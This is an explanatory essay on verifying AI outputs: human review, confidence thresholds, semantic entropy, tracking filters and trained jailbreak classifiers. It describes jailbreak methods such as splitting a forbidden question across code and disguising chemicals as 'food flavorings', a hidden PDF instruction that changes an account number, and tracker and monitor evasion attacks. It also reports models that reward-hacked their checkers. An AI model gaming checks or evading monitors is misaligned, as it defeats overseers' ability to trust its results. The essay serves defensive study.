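People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, where someone looks for a particular object in many pictures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed forbidden objects four times as often when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when 50 per cent did. One cause is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners are prone to it, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when they become rare.

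Checking invoices probably poses a similar problem to searching pictures, though the tasks differ. A clerk who checks a model that errs once in a thousand invoices might work for days without finding a mistake. According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a company has to pay people to stay attentive, because they almost never find an error.

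Reviewers also miss errors when they check a description of the work instead of the work itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. In another task, a participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the shopping basket contained only two.

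In a second study by the same researchers, participants judged finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable". Among three display designs, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list comparing the answer with the requirements. The differences are tentative because each study had only 12 participants, but a display that makes the process look orderly may make reviewers too confident in the answer.

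### How much people can review

Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes about 83 hours, more than ten clerks can do in an eight-hour day. If another check flags 6 per cent of the invoices and the clerks review only those, the work takes five hours.

A clerk can compare four fields with a scan in thirty seconds. If the clerk has to look up the order or call the supplier, and this takes five minutes per invoice, the 600 flagged invoices take 50 hours. Checking facts in free text is also slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid participants who verified single AI-written sentences by searching the web managed about 25 an hour. At that speed, 10,000 sentences would take 400 hours and 600 would take 24.

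Flagging saves reviewers time but limits how many errors they can catch. In the earlier example of a model that misreads 5 per cent of 10,000 invoices, the check flags 400 errors and 190 correct readings. If clerks recognise 80 per cent of the flagged errors, they stop 320, or 64 per cent of all errors. They can't stop the 100 that the check missed. But two in three of the invoices they see were misread, instead of one in 20, which should help them stay alert. This advantage disappears if the model improves so much that most flags are false alarms.

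Clerks can cover part of the gap by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged invoices. Reviewing 200 each working day takes an hour and 40 minutes and turns up about two errors. This prevents very little directly, but after a month the company has about 40 examples of errors that its check misses and can write new rules for them.

### Ways to improve review

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people should see only the cases where an AI is unsure. Their AI judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right on only 60.5 per cent, and people were right on 71.3 per cent. Letting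 people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The gain took a lot of human work. Each of the 280 sentences had about 5.5 human ratings. At 25 ratings an hour, that is roughly 61 hours for about 30 more correct verdicts, or two hours for each. The method also misses confident mistakes, such as those that Kang and colleagues found in street video.

The same researchers tried giving people help from the AI on the doubtful sentences. They varied what people saw and compared the results with those of people who worked unaided:

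- When people saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they were right up to 86 per cent of the time if the AI was right, against 71 per cent unaided. But they did significantly worse than unaided if the AI was wrong, so they gained little overall.
- When they saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, they were right 79 per cent of the time if the AI was right. If it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided (64.0 against 61.5 per cent).
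- Seeing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed them.

In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests that showing radiologists a system's confidence and reasoning could help guard against automation bias. In the fact-checking experiments, however, adding such information to a verdict made people rely on the verdict too much.

With evidence alone, the combined accuracy of AI and people rose to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of that improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised participants, the combination reached 90.3 per cent without any help. Evidence then made no significant difference, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone. For the invoice reader, highlighting where the amount appears on the scan would probably be better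 than displaying "1,480 euros, 95 per cent certain".

Reviewers can also judge before they see the output. A clerk types in the amount from the scan, then the software shows the model's reading and flags any difference. This prevents the clerk from copying a wrong amount, and two independent readings of a sum in euros will rarely be wrong in the same way. But it takes as long as entering the data by hand, and a clerk who sees the model's answer afterwards may still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees assessed mammograms first and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted it more than themselves. We can't tell from these reasons how much judging first improves accuracy. To keep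 the benefit of judging first, the company could send every disagreement to a second clerk who doesn't know which reading came from the model.

Planting errors helps address the problem that real ones are rare. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly putting deliberate mistakes into an AI's advice and recording whether users reject them. The company could plant 20 wrong amounts a day and have software block those payments even if a clerk approves them. It could then measure what share of errors its clerks catch instead of guessing.

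It is less clear whether planted errors make people more attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. The measured rate also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). For example, clerks who find every misplaced decimal point may still miss a changed account number.

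Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes little effort. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had read such a warning later reported noticing some mistakes, against 81.6 per cent of those who had not. But this measure doesn't show how many mistakes they noticed, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

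### Attacks that people can't see

Human review has a particular advantage against attacks on a model's perception. Deutsche Telekom notes that people mostly can't recognise the changes an attacker makes to an input. This also means that the changes don't mislead them. If an attacker alters a few pixels so that a model reads a stop sign as a speed limit, a person who looks at the same picture still sees a stop sign and can tell that the output is wrong without finding the altered pixels.

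The same applies to a PDF with a hidden instruction to the model. The page the clerk sees still shows the supplier's real account number, but the model has returned another one, so comparing the two reveals the attack. A clerk who sees only the output might still notice that a local plumber suddenly has an account abroad.

A person who sees only a plausible output has no sign that anything is wrong. In the attacks on street scenes by Xiao and colleagues, anyone would have noticed that the model's output was a picture of Hello Kitty, but an empty road looks normal to someone who can't see the pedestrian in the original image. Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's habit of approving commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so an attacker who controls an agent could wait until the user has approved dozens of harmless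 ones.

Comparing the output with the input doesn't help if the input is false. A fraudster can copy a real supplier's invoice and print a different account number on it. The model reads the number correctly, and the clerk confirms that it matches the invoice. To discover the fraud, the clerk has to compare the number with the one on file or call the supplier on a telephone number that didn't come from the invoice.

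## Stochastic filters

In its white paper, Deutsche Telekom gives stochastic post-processing 1 point and a fixed rule 2, but does not define stochastic post-processing. Elsewhere the paper uses "stochastic" for AI systems that follow rules learned from data, so the term probably includes a second trained model that checks the first. The main kinds of stochastic filter are confidence thresholds, state estimators, repeated sampling and trained output classifiers. They work so differently that a single score can't be right for all of them.

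### Confidence thresholds

Many models can output a confidence with each answer, usually the probability they assign to it. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system abstains and the fallback takes over. The system's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. A higher threshold reduces coverage, but it also reduces the error rate on the remaining cases if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

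*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this trade-off for six general-purpose language models deciding whether texts were harmful. It used about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public collections. Qwen2.5-32B got 13.6 per cent wrong when it decided every case, but only 4.4 per cent wrong on the half of the texts where it was most confident. OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell by a much smaller proportion, from 32.2 to 24.7 per cent, because its confidence was much worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

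A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 90 per cent are correct. This matters when a company uses the confidence to work out costs. Suppose a clerk's review costs 2 euros and a wrong payment loses the company 1,000 euros. A review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.2 per cent, so the company has a clerk review any reading with a confidence below 99.8 per cent. If the model gives a confidence of 99.9 per cent to readings that are right only 98 per cent of the time, the system skips reviews that would each have prevented an average loss of 20 euros.

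All six models in Hu's test were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, converts a model's confidence into odds and raises these to the power 1/T, where T is chosen to fit the model's past results. The best T for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0. With this T, a confidence of 99.9 per cent, or odds of 999 to 1, becomes odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68 per cent. The correction reduced the calibration error of the six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

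Temperature scaling doesn't change which answers the model is most confident about. If a company sends a clerk the tenth of its invoices that the model is least certain about, the clerk gets the same invoices with or without temperature scaling.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold so that the check rejects at most a set share of correct answers. Suppose a developer wants a traffic-sign check to accept the right label at least 95 per cent of the time:

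1. The developer collects 99 pictures that the model has not trained on and whose right labels are known.
2. For each picture, the software records the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. The software sorts these 99 probabilities and takes the fifth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 8 per cent.
4. For a new picture, the check accepts every label with a probability of at least 8 per cent.

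In general, with n pictures and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest probability, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Here k is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

This works because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when added to the ranking. The check rejects the right label only if the new picture takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent. This limit holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists of accepted labels.

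If the check accepts only one label, the car can act on it. If it accepts both 100 and 120 as the speed limit, the car can keep to 100 as a safe default.

The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so it can be weaker for pictures where the system acts alone. For example, the check might reject the right label for 50 out of 1,000 pictures, or 5 per cent. If it accepts only one label for 600 of these pictures, and all 50 failures are among them, 8.3 per cent of those 600 labels are wrong.

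The proof also assumes that the new picture and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 pictures is equally likely. The assumption fails if the developer collected the old pictures in summer and the car is driving through snow. It also fails under attack, because an attacker deliberately chooses a picture that is unusual for the model.

One response is to estimate uncertainty from information outside the model. An "uncertainty wrapper" is a separate component that draws on such information. If a rain sensor shows heavy rain, for instance, a wrapper could raise the estimated uncertainty even though the model's own confidence is still high. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German guidance document on uncertainty in machine learning, includes an example of a wrapper for traffic signs. Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute that helped develop the document,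 has worked on these wrappers since 2019.

### State estimators

A state estimator predicts the next output from earlier ones. The best known is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. It keeps an estimate of an object's position and speed, and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. At each step it predicts the object's next position, compares the prediction with the new detection, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the detection.

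To use the filter as an output check, engineers add a gate, which discards detections too far from the prediction. In one dimension, the gate accepts a detection if

(z − x)² / (P + R) ≤ g²

where z is the detected position, x the predicted position, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's errors. A variance is the square of a typical error, and g sets how many typical errors the gate allows. A common choice is 3.

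Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second. The car checks its camera ten times a second, so the filter predicts a distance of 39 metres for the next picture. The prediction's typical error is 0.4 metres and the camera's is 0.3 metres, so P + R is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, which corresponds to a combined error of 0.5 metres. With g = 3, the gate accepts any distance between 37.5 and 40.5 metres.

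If the camera model outputs 38.6 metres, the gate accepts it. The filter then moves its estimate from the predicted 39 metres towards this value by P / (P + R), or 64 per cent, of the difference, which gives 38.74 metres. If the model outputs 55 metres, perhaps because it has confused the lorry with the vehicle in front of it, the gate discards the detection and the filter keeps its prediction.

After a rejection, the filter has no new evidence, so its uncertainty grows. If P increases by 0.1 at each step, the gate will accept deviations of up to 1.8 metres after one rejection and 3.4 metres after ten. The wider gate allows the filter to find the lorry again if its prediction was wrong. The simplest rule, a fixed limit on how far an object can jump, lacks this flexibility.

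If errors follow a normal distribution, a gate with g = 3 rejects 0.27 per cent of correct detections. At ten pictures a second, that is about one every 37 seconds. These false alarms are harmless because the prediction easily covers a gap of a tenth of a second.

The gate can be dangerous if the software treats every unexpected detection as an error. A pedestrian who steps out from behind the lorry is far from any predicted position. Tracking software therefore usually starts a new track for such a detection and confirms it if the next few pictures contain matching detections. An attacker can also evade the gate by shifting the detections gradually, so that each one stays inside it.

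### Repeated sampling

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation to look for confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model makes up arbitrarily. A model that makes up an answer is likely to give a different one when asked again.

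A direct comparison of the wording would raise too many alarms, because "The supplier agreed to 2 per cent off" and "They accepted a 2% discount" mean the same. Semantic entropy therefore measures disagreement in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple version:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
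3. The software calculates each group's share of the answers, p.
4. It calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose the invoice system runs the same query ten times to find what discount a supplier accepted. Six answers mean 2 per cent, three mean no discount and one means 5 per cent. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. A company that set its threshold at 0.5 would send this question to a clerk.

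According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Farquhar and colleagues' method detected errors consistently better than confidence measures based on individual tokens, in both short answers and longer texts. Models were also more accurate overall when they answered only the questions with low entropy.

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how common this is on seven datasets. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39 per cent, on a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 per cent, on summaries of financial documents. A company that relied on the method to check summaries of its suppliers' letters might therefore miss nearly all the errors.

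Independent wrong answers would rarely match in such a large output space, so these errors must have a common cause. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy only measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or learned something false, it can give one wrong answer a higher probability than any other answer.

Token probabilities help detect some wrong answers on which all the samples agree. On six of the seven datasets, the typical wrong answer of this kind had less certain tokens than the typical right one. But between 21 and 56 per cent of these wrong answers had more certain tokens than the typical right answer. Hu also found that token probabilities were a better guide to errors than agreement between five sampled answers, though that test had only two options, which makes it easy for samples to agree.

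Sampling also takes a lot of computing. Ten samples need about ten times as much as one, and grouping them takes up to 90 comparisons, because the software has to test each of the 45 pairs in both directions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a substitute that needs less computing, semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers that estimate the entropy from the model's internal numbers without repeated sampling.

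### Trained output classifiers

A trained output classifier is a second model that scores the first model's output for forbidden or wrong content. Developers train it on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It can recognise the same idea in many wordings, but it also learns accidental patterns. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, mentions a study of the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. The study found that the service was significantly more likely to rate a text as toxic if it was in German.

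*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thoroughly tested systems of this type. Anthropic developed it to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Its main aim was to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers used software to translate and paraphrase these, add known jailbreak techniques and generate new attacks. They also included many harmless texts to reduce false alarms, then trained one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs.

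After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer immediately. The researchers trained the classifier to predict the label of a whole text from every possible beginning of that text. They chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms on several sets of ordinary questions below fixed limits, such as an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations.

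The researchers first invited people to attack an early version that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to 15,000 dollars for a jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so it would have been useless as a product.

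One report at first seemed to succeed. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. In an automated test with attacks kept out of the training data, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. They raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

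In a separate test of the early version, 14 per cent of a sample of the participants' prompts succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. This is evidence against Deutsche Telekom's view that limiting inputs does almost nothing against attacks.

BlueDot Impact reports that Anthropic later ran a public challenge offering $20,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. One participant succeeded within the week, and several others came close.

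### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Attackers had found two weaknesses in the older design. They could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and tell the model to reassemble them. They could also tell the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier did not receive the question, so it couldn't decode the disguised words.

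The new classifier therefore scores the answer together with the question. This required more computation, so the researchers added a first stage that needs little, a linear probe. It calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing. About 5.5 per cent of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier, and the software then combines the two scores.

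The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the usual detail.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the filter (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
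| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. The final version adds less than 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, assuming the old design in this comparison added about as much as the 2025 classifiers did.

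The improvement in security is less certain because the numbers are small. The three newer versions together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the old design, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The refusal rate fell from 0.073 per cent to a final 0.05 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, which is a fairer comparison than the one they also make with the 0.38 per cent from 2025.

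No paid attacker found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The filter can reduce the harm even when an attack gets past it, because disguising an answer makes the model worse at the task. Without disguise, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. With two attack methods that split up the question and disguised the answer, it got 32.3 and 49 per cent right.

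### An independent comparison

Anthropic produced all these measurements of its own filter. Hu's comparison is independent, but it covers other, smaller systems. Besides the six general-purpose models, it includes four "guards", which are models trained specifically to recognise harmful content.

The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9 per cent of harmless texts on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent, partly because its developers designed it for only four kinds of harm and the test included many others. A company that buys such a filter therefore needs to test it on the kind of content the company handles.

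The general-purpose models varied even more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 per cent of harmful ones. Some of their verdicts depended on irrelevant details. The models had to answer A to flag a text and B to let it pass. Hu swapped the letters in tests of four of the models on three collections, and the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of the 12 cases.

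Gemma-2-9B caught 92.5 per cent of harmful texts and flagged 27.2 per cent of harmless ones. If one text in a thousand were harmful, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Newer and larger models may do better, but these results show that a high detection rate in one laboratory's test is weak evidence about filters in general.

### Rules and filters on the same task

The best direct tests of whether fixed rules beat stochastic filters come from mathematics. Developers train language models to solve math problems by rewarding correct answers, so they need software to compare each answer with a known solution. That software can apply fixed rules or use another language model.

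*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three sets of rules on four collections of problems. Over 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct. But the rules also rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, often because the answers were written in a different form. For example, a rule may not recognise that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours. On general science questions, the rules rejected more than 40 per cent of correct answers.

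*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a comparison of rules and a language model as checkers of answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of the correct ones. The language model accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the correct ones.

These results support Deutsche Telekom's ranking, but the task favours rules because the checker already has the right answer and only needs to recognise other ways of writing it. This is much easier than checking an invoice or a summary.

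Even here, a filter can improve on rules alone. Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. The combined system accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98 per cent of the answers it accepted were still correct. A model trained with this combined check averaged 57.3 per cent on six sets of problems, compared with 55.0 per cent for one trained with rules alone.

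The combined check became less reliable when the researchers replaced the second-look model with one trained specifically for the job. The trained checker judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than the untrained version. But after about 450 rounds of training, the model that was learning mathematics had found a way to fool the checker into accepting a single symbol such as "{", or a long string of nonsense, as correct. This happened because the training rewarded whatever the checker accepted, even though nobody had planned an attack.

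Huang and colleagues then tried 13 such tricks on a range of checkers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 61.6 per cent of the wrong answers that came with a certain kind of explanation. Larger models were usually harder to fool. The most robust checkers were trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. One of these, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1 per cent of wrong answers for each of the main kinds of trick, and it remained robust when the researchers used it in training. Trained filters therefore differ in how easily they can be fooled.

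Rules can fail in the same way if they test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right label for each example, so some models learned to list the labels instead. In one case this happened on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. With the same fault, the invoice reader would accept 18,401 euros instead of 18,400.

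Both kinds of check get worse on unfamiliar outputs, but in different ways. Rules for comparing answers mostly reject what they do not cover, and Huang and colleagues found that they rejected more correct answers as the models writing the answers became more capable. Trained filters can err in either direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, a language model judged answers without a known solution, and the share of wrong answers it detected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing them improved. For payments, a wrongful rejection takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrongful acceptance can cost the whole amount, so the rules' tendency to reject is usually preferable.

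Filters are the better choice when nobody can write down the plausible set. One text in Hu's test stated that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no insult or swear word, so a list of banned words would let it pass, but Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B both flagged it. A list of chemical names would not have caught an answer that called the chemicals food flavourings.

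For the invoice reader, rules are better for checking check digits, dates and totals, while a filter might help with the written summaries or with invoices that look unusual for their supplier. Deutsche Telekom's sixth premise is therefore right for outputs that can be checked against an exact standard, but wrong as a general ranking. Its scale gives 2 points to a ceiling of 50,000 euros, which misses most misread digits, but 1 point to a filter that cuts successful attacks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent.

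## Natural perturbations and targeted attacks compared

Deutsche Telekom's third premise, that limiting outputs helps against both natural perturbations and targeted attacks, is correct, but limits usually help less against attacks. A fraudster can look for a wrong output that the company's check accepts, whereas a crease in a scan causes the same misreading whatever check the company uses.

### Average and worst case

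Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month and its model garbles the account number on 100 of them at random. The check digits catch about 99. The remaining number probably matches no existing account, in which case the bank returns the money.

Now suppose one more invoice is a forgery for 20,000 euros, showing the fraudster's own account number. The account is real, so its number passes the check and the company pays. The check has caught 99 of 101 wrong account numbers, or 98 per cent, but missed the only one that caused a large loss.

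For natural errors, a company mainly needs to know the average detection rate, weighted by how often each error occurs and how much it costs. For attacks, it needs to know whether the plausible set contains any harmful output that an attacker can bring about. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put this into a formula. Let α be the share of cases that come from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a harmful output past the check, and λ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per case is then at least

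α × σ × λ

If one invoice in 10,000 is forged, the check never catches forgeries, and each one costs the company 20,000 euros, the loss averages 2 euros per invoice, or 20,000 euros a month. The formula does not include the check's detection rate for accidental errors, so the company would still lose 20,000 euros a month to forgeries if it caught 99.99 per cent of garbled numbers instead of 99.

A list of known supplier accounts lowers σ. If it stops 19 of 20 forgeries, the expected loss falls to 10 cents per invoice. The list also catches nearly all random misreadings, because a misread number will almost never match another supplier's account. Its main drawback is false alarms, since every new supplier's first invoice fails the check until someone adds the account.

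Some fraud still gets through. A fraudster may persuade a clerk that a supplier has changed banks, or a listed supplier may bill for goods it never delivered. If the check accepts any listed account on any invoice, a dishonest supplier could also try to redirect other suppliers' payments to itself, so the company should check that the account belongs to the supplier that sent the order confirmation.

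Attackers can also try again after a rejection. If a check catches 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. An attacker who learns from each rejection will probably need fewer.

### A tracker that absorbs random errors

Even without an output check, models withstand natural perturbations much better than targeted attacks. In tests of traffic-sign models, Berghoff and colleagues found that at least 93.9 per cent of correctly read pictures were still read correctly under random noise, small rotations and changes in brightness. When they instead searched for the worst combination of small changes to all the pixels, they found almost no pictures that the more accurate of their two models would always read correctly.

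A tracker adds a check on top of such a model. It matches the objects that a car's camera model detects in one picture with those in the next, and usually predicts their movement with a Kalman filter. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied trackers that receive 30 pictures a second. With the recommended settings, the tracker accepts a new object only after the model detects it in six pictures, and drops an object only after 60 pictures without a detection.

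This works very well against random errors. If the model missed a car in half of all pictures, and the misses were independent of each other, the chance of missing it in 60 given pictures in a row would be about one in 10¹⁸. Even if it missed the car in nine pictures out of ten, the chance would be under 0.2 per cent.

The tracker also stopped most attacks aimed only at the camera model. To make a car disappear reliably, such an attack had to hide it in 60 consecutive pictures, which required a success rate of over 98 per cent per picture. No attack known at the time came close to that rate. Attacks that hid the car for a shorter time succeeded in at most about 25 per cent of tests.

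Jia and colleagues then designed an attack on the camera model and the tracker together. It shifted the car's apparent position by a small enough amount that the tracker accepted the new position and inferred a false direction of travel. The attack succeeded in nearly every test when it fooled the model in three consecutive pictures. With only one picture, it succeeded in 30 to 50 per cent of tests, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

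The tracker's waiting times, which absorb random errors, made this attack worse. The false track could last two seconds after the attack ended, and the real car could stay missing for the fifth of a second the tracker needed to accept it as a new object. Shorter waiting times did not solve the problem, since the attack still needed only two or three pictures on average.

The success rates would probably be lower on a real road. Jia and colleagues altered recorded video instead of real objects, used one camera model, and picked 20 suitable clips from a sample of 100. They also counted an attack as successful when the tracker lost the car, whether or not this would have caused an accident. But the experiment is still good evidence that a check that works very well against random errors can work poorly against an attacker who knows how it works.

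### Safety monitors for insulin pumps

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and adjusts the flow of insulin. A safety monitor can check each command and block those it expects to cause harm. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested such monitors in two simulated systems, under both random noise and attack.

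They trained two types of monitor, one of which used the last 30 minutes of data. They also trained a second version of each with expert knowledge, by penalising verdicts that contradicted a set of medical safety rules. Under one rule, any command other than stopping the insulin is unsafe when blood glucose is below 70 mg/dl.

To imitate natural errors, the researchers added random noise to the sensor readings. For the attacks, they used a monitor's internal numbers to calculate small changes to the readings and commands. In one example, a barely visible change switched the monitor's verdict from "unsafe" with 93 per cent confidence to "safe" with 99.98 per cent confidence.

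In both systems, the monitors without expert knowledge changed more of their verdicts under attack than under noise. Expert knowledge reduced the share of changed verdicts by up to 22.2 per cent under noise and up to 54.2 per cent under attack. It may have helped more against attacks because the rules made the monitors rely less on accidental patterns in the data, which an attacker can exploit.

Attackers who could not see inside the monitor did less damage. When the researchers calculated the changes on a substitute model, the more vulnerable type of monitor changed fewer than 23 per cent of its verdicts, about half as many as with full access.

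Expert knowledge had mixed effects on ordinary performance. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. In one system, expert knowledge raised the simpler monitor's score from 0.89 to 0.91 but lowered the score of the monitor with 30 minutes of data from 0.93 to 0.86. The attack was also basic and calculated its changes in a single step, so a determined attacker would probably do better against every version.

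### When the check's own input is false

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) explains why attacks on a monitor differ in kind from random errors. It deals with monitors like the one in the Simplex architecture, but in mobile phone networks. Engineers can measure how often random errors occur and calculate the risk of failure, but an attacker who controls the measurements may keep the monitor from ever switching to the trusted controller. According to the paper, all earlier guarantees its authors knew of assumed that the monitor made either no errors or only random ones.

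For the car that needs about 43 metres to stop behind a stationary lorry, an extra margin of two metres prevents nearly all late switches if the distance sensor is usually accurate to within half a metre. But if an attacker makes the sensor report 100 metres whatever the real distance, the model keeps controlling the car until the crash, and a margin large enough to prevent this would stop the car from driving at all.

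A second sensor that works differently helps more than a larger margin. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of safety in machines controlled by software, points out that an attacker finds it harder to deceive a camera, a radar and a laser scanner at once than just one of them.

### The record against adaptive attackers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that anyone who proposes a defence should also try an adaptive attack on it. Researchers have tested many published defences this way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the early results for image models and similar systems, beginning with ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

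The 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues is especially informative because nearly all of its 13 defences had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Most of the defences gave no measurable protection against attacks tailored to them. The designers accepted the result in all but one case, where the team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues do not conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless, and some of the defences may still make an attack harder.

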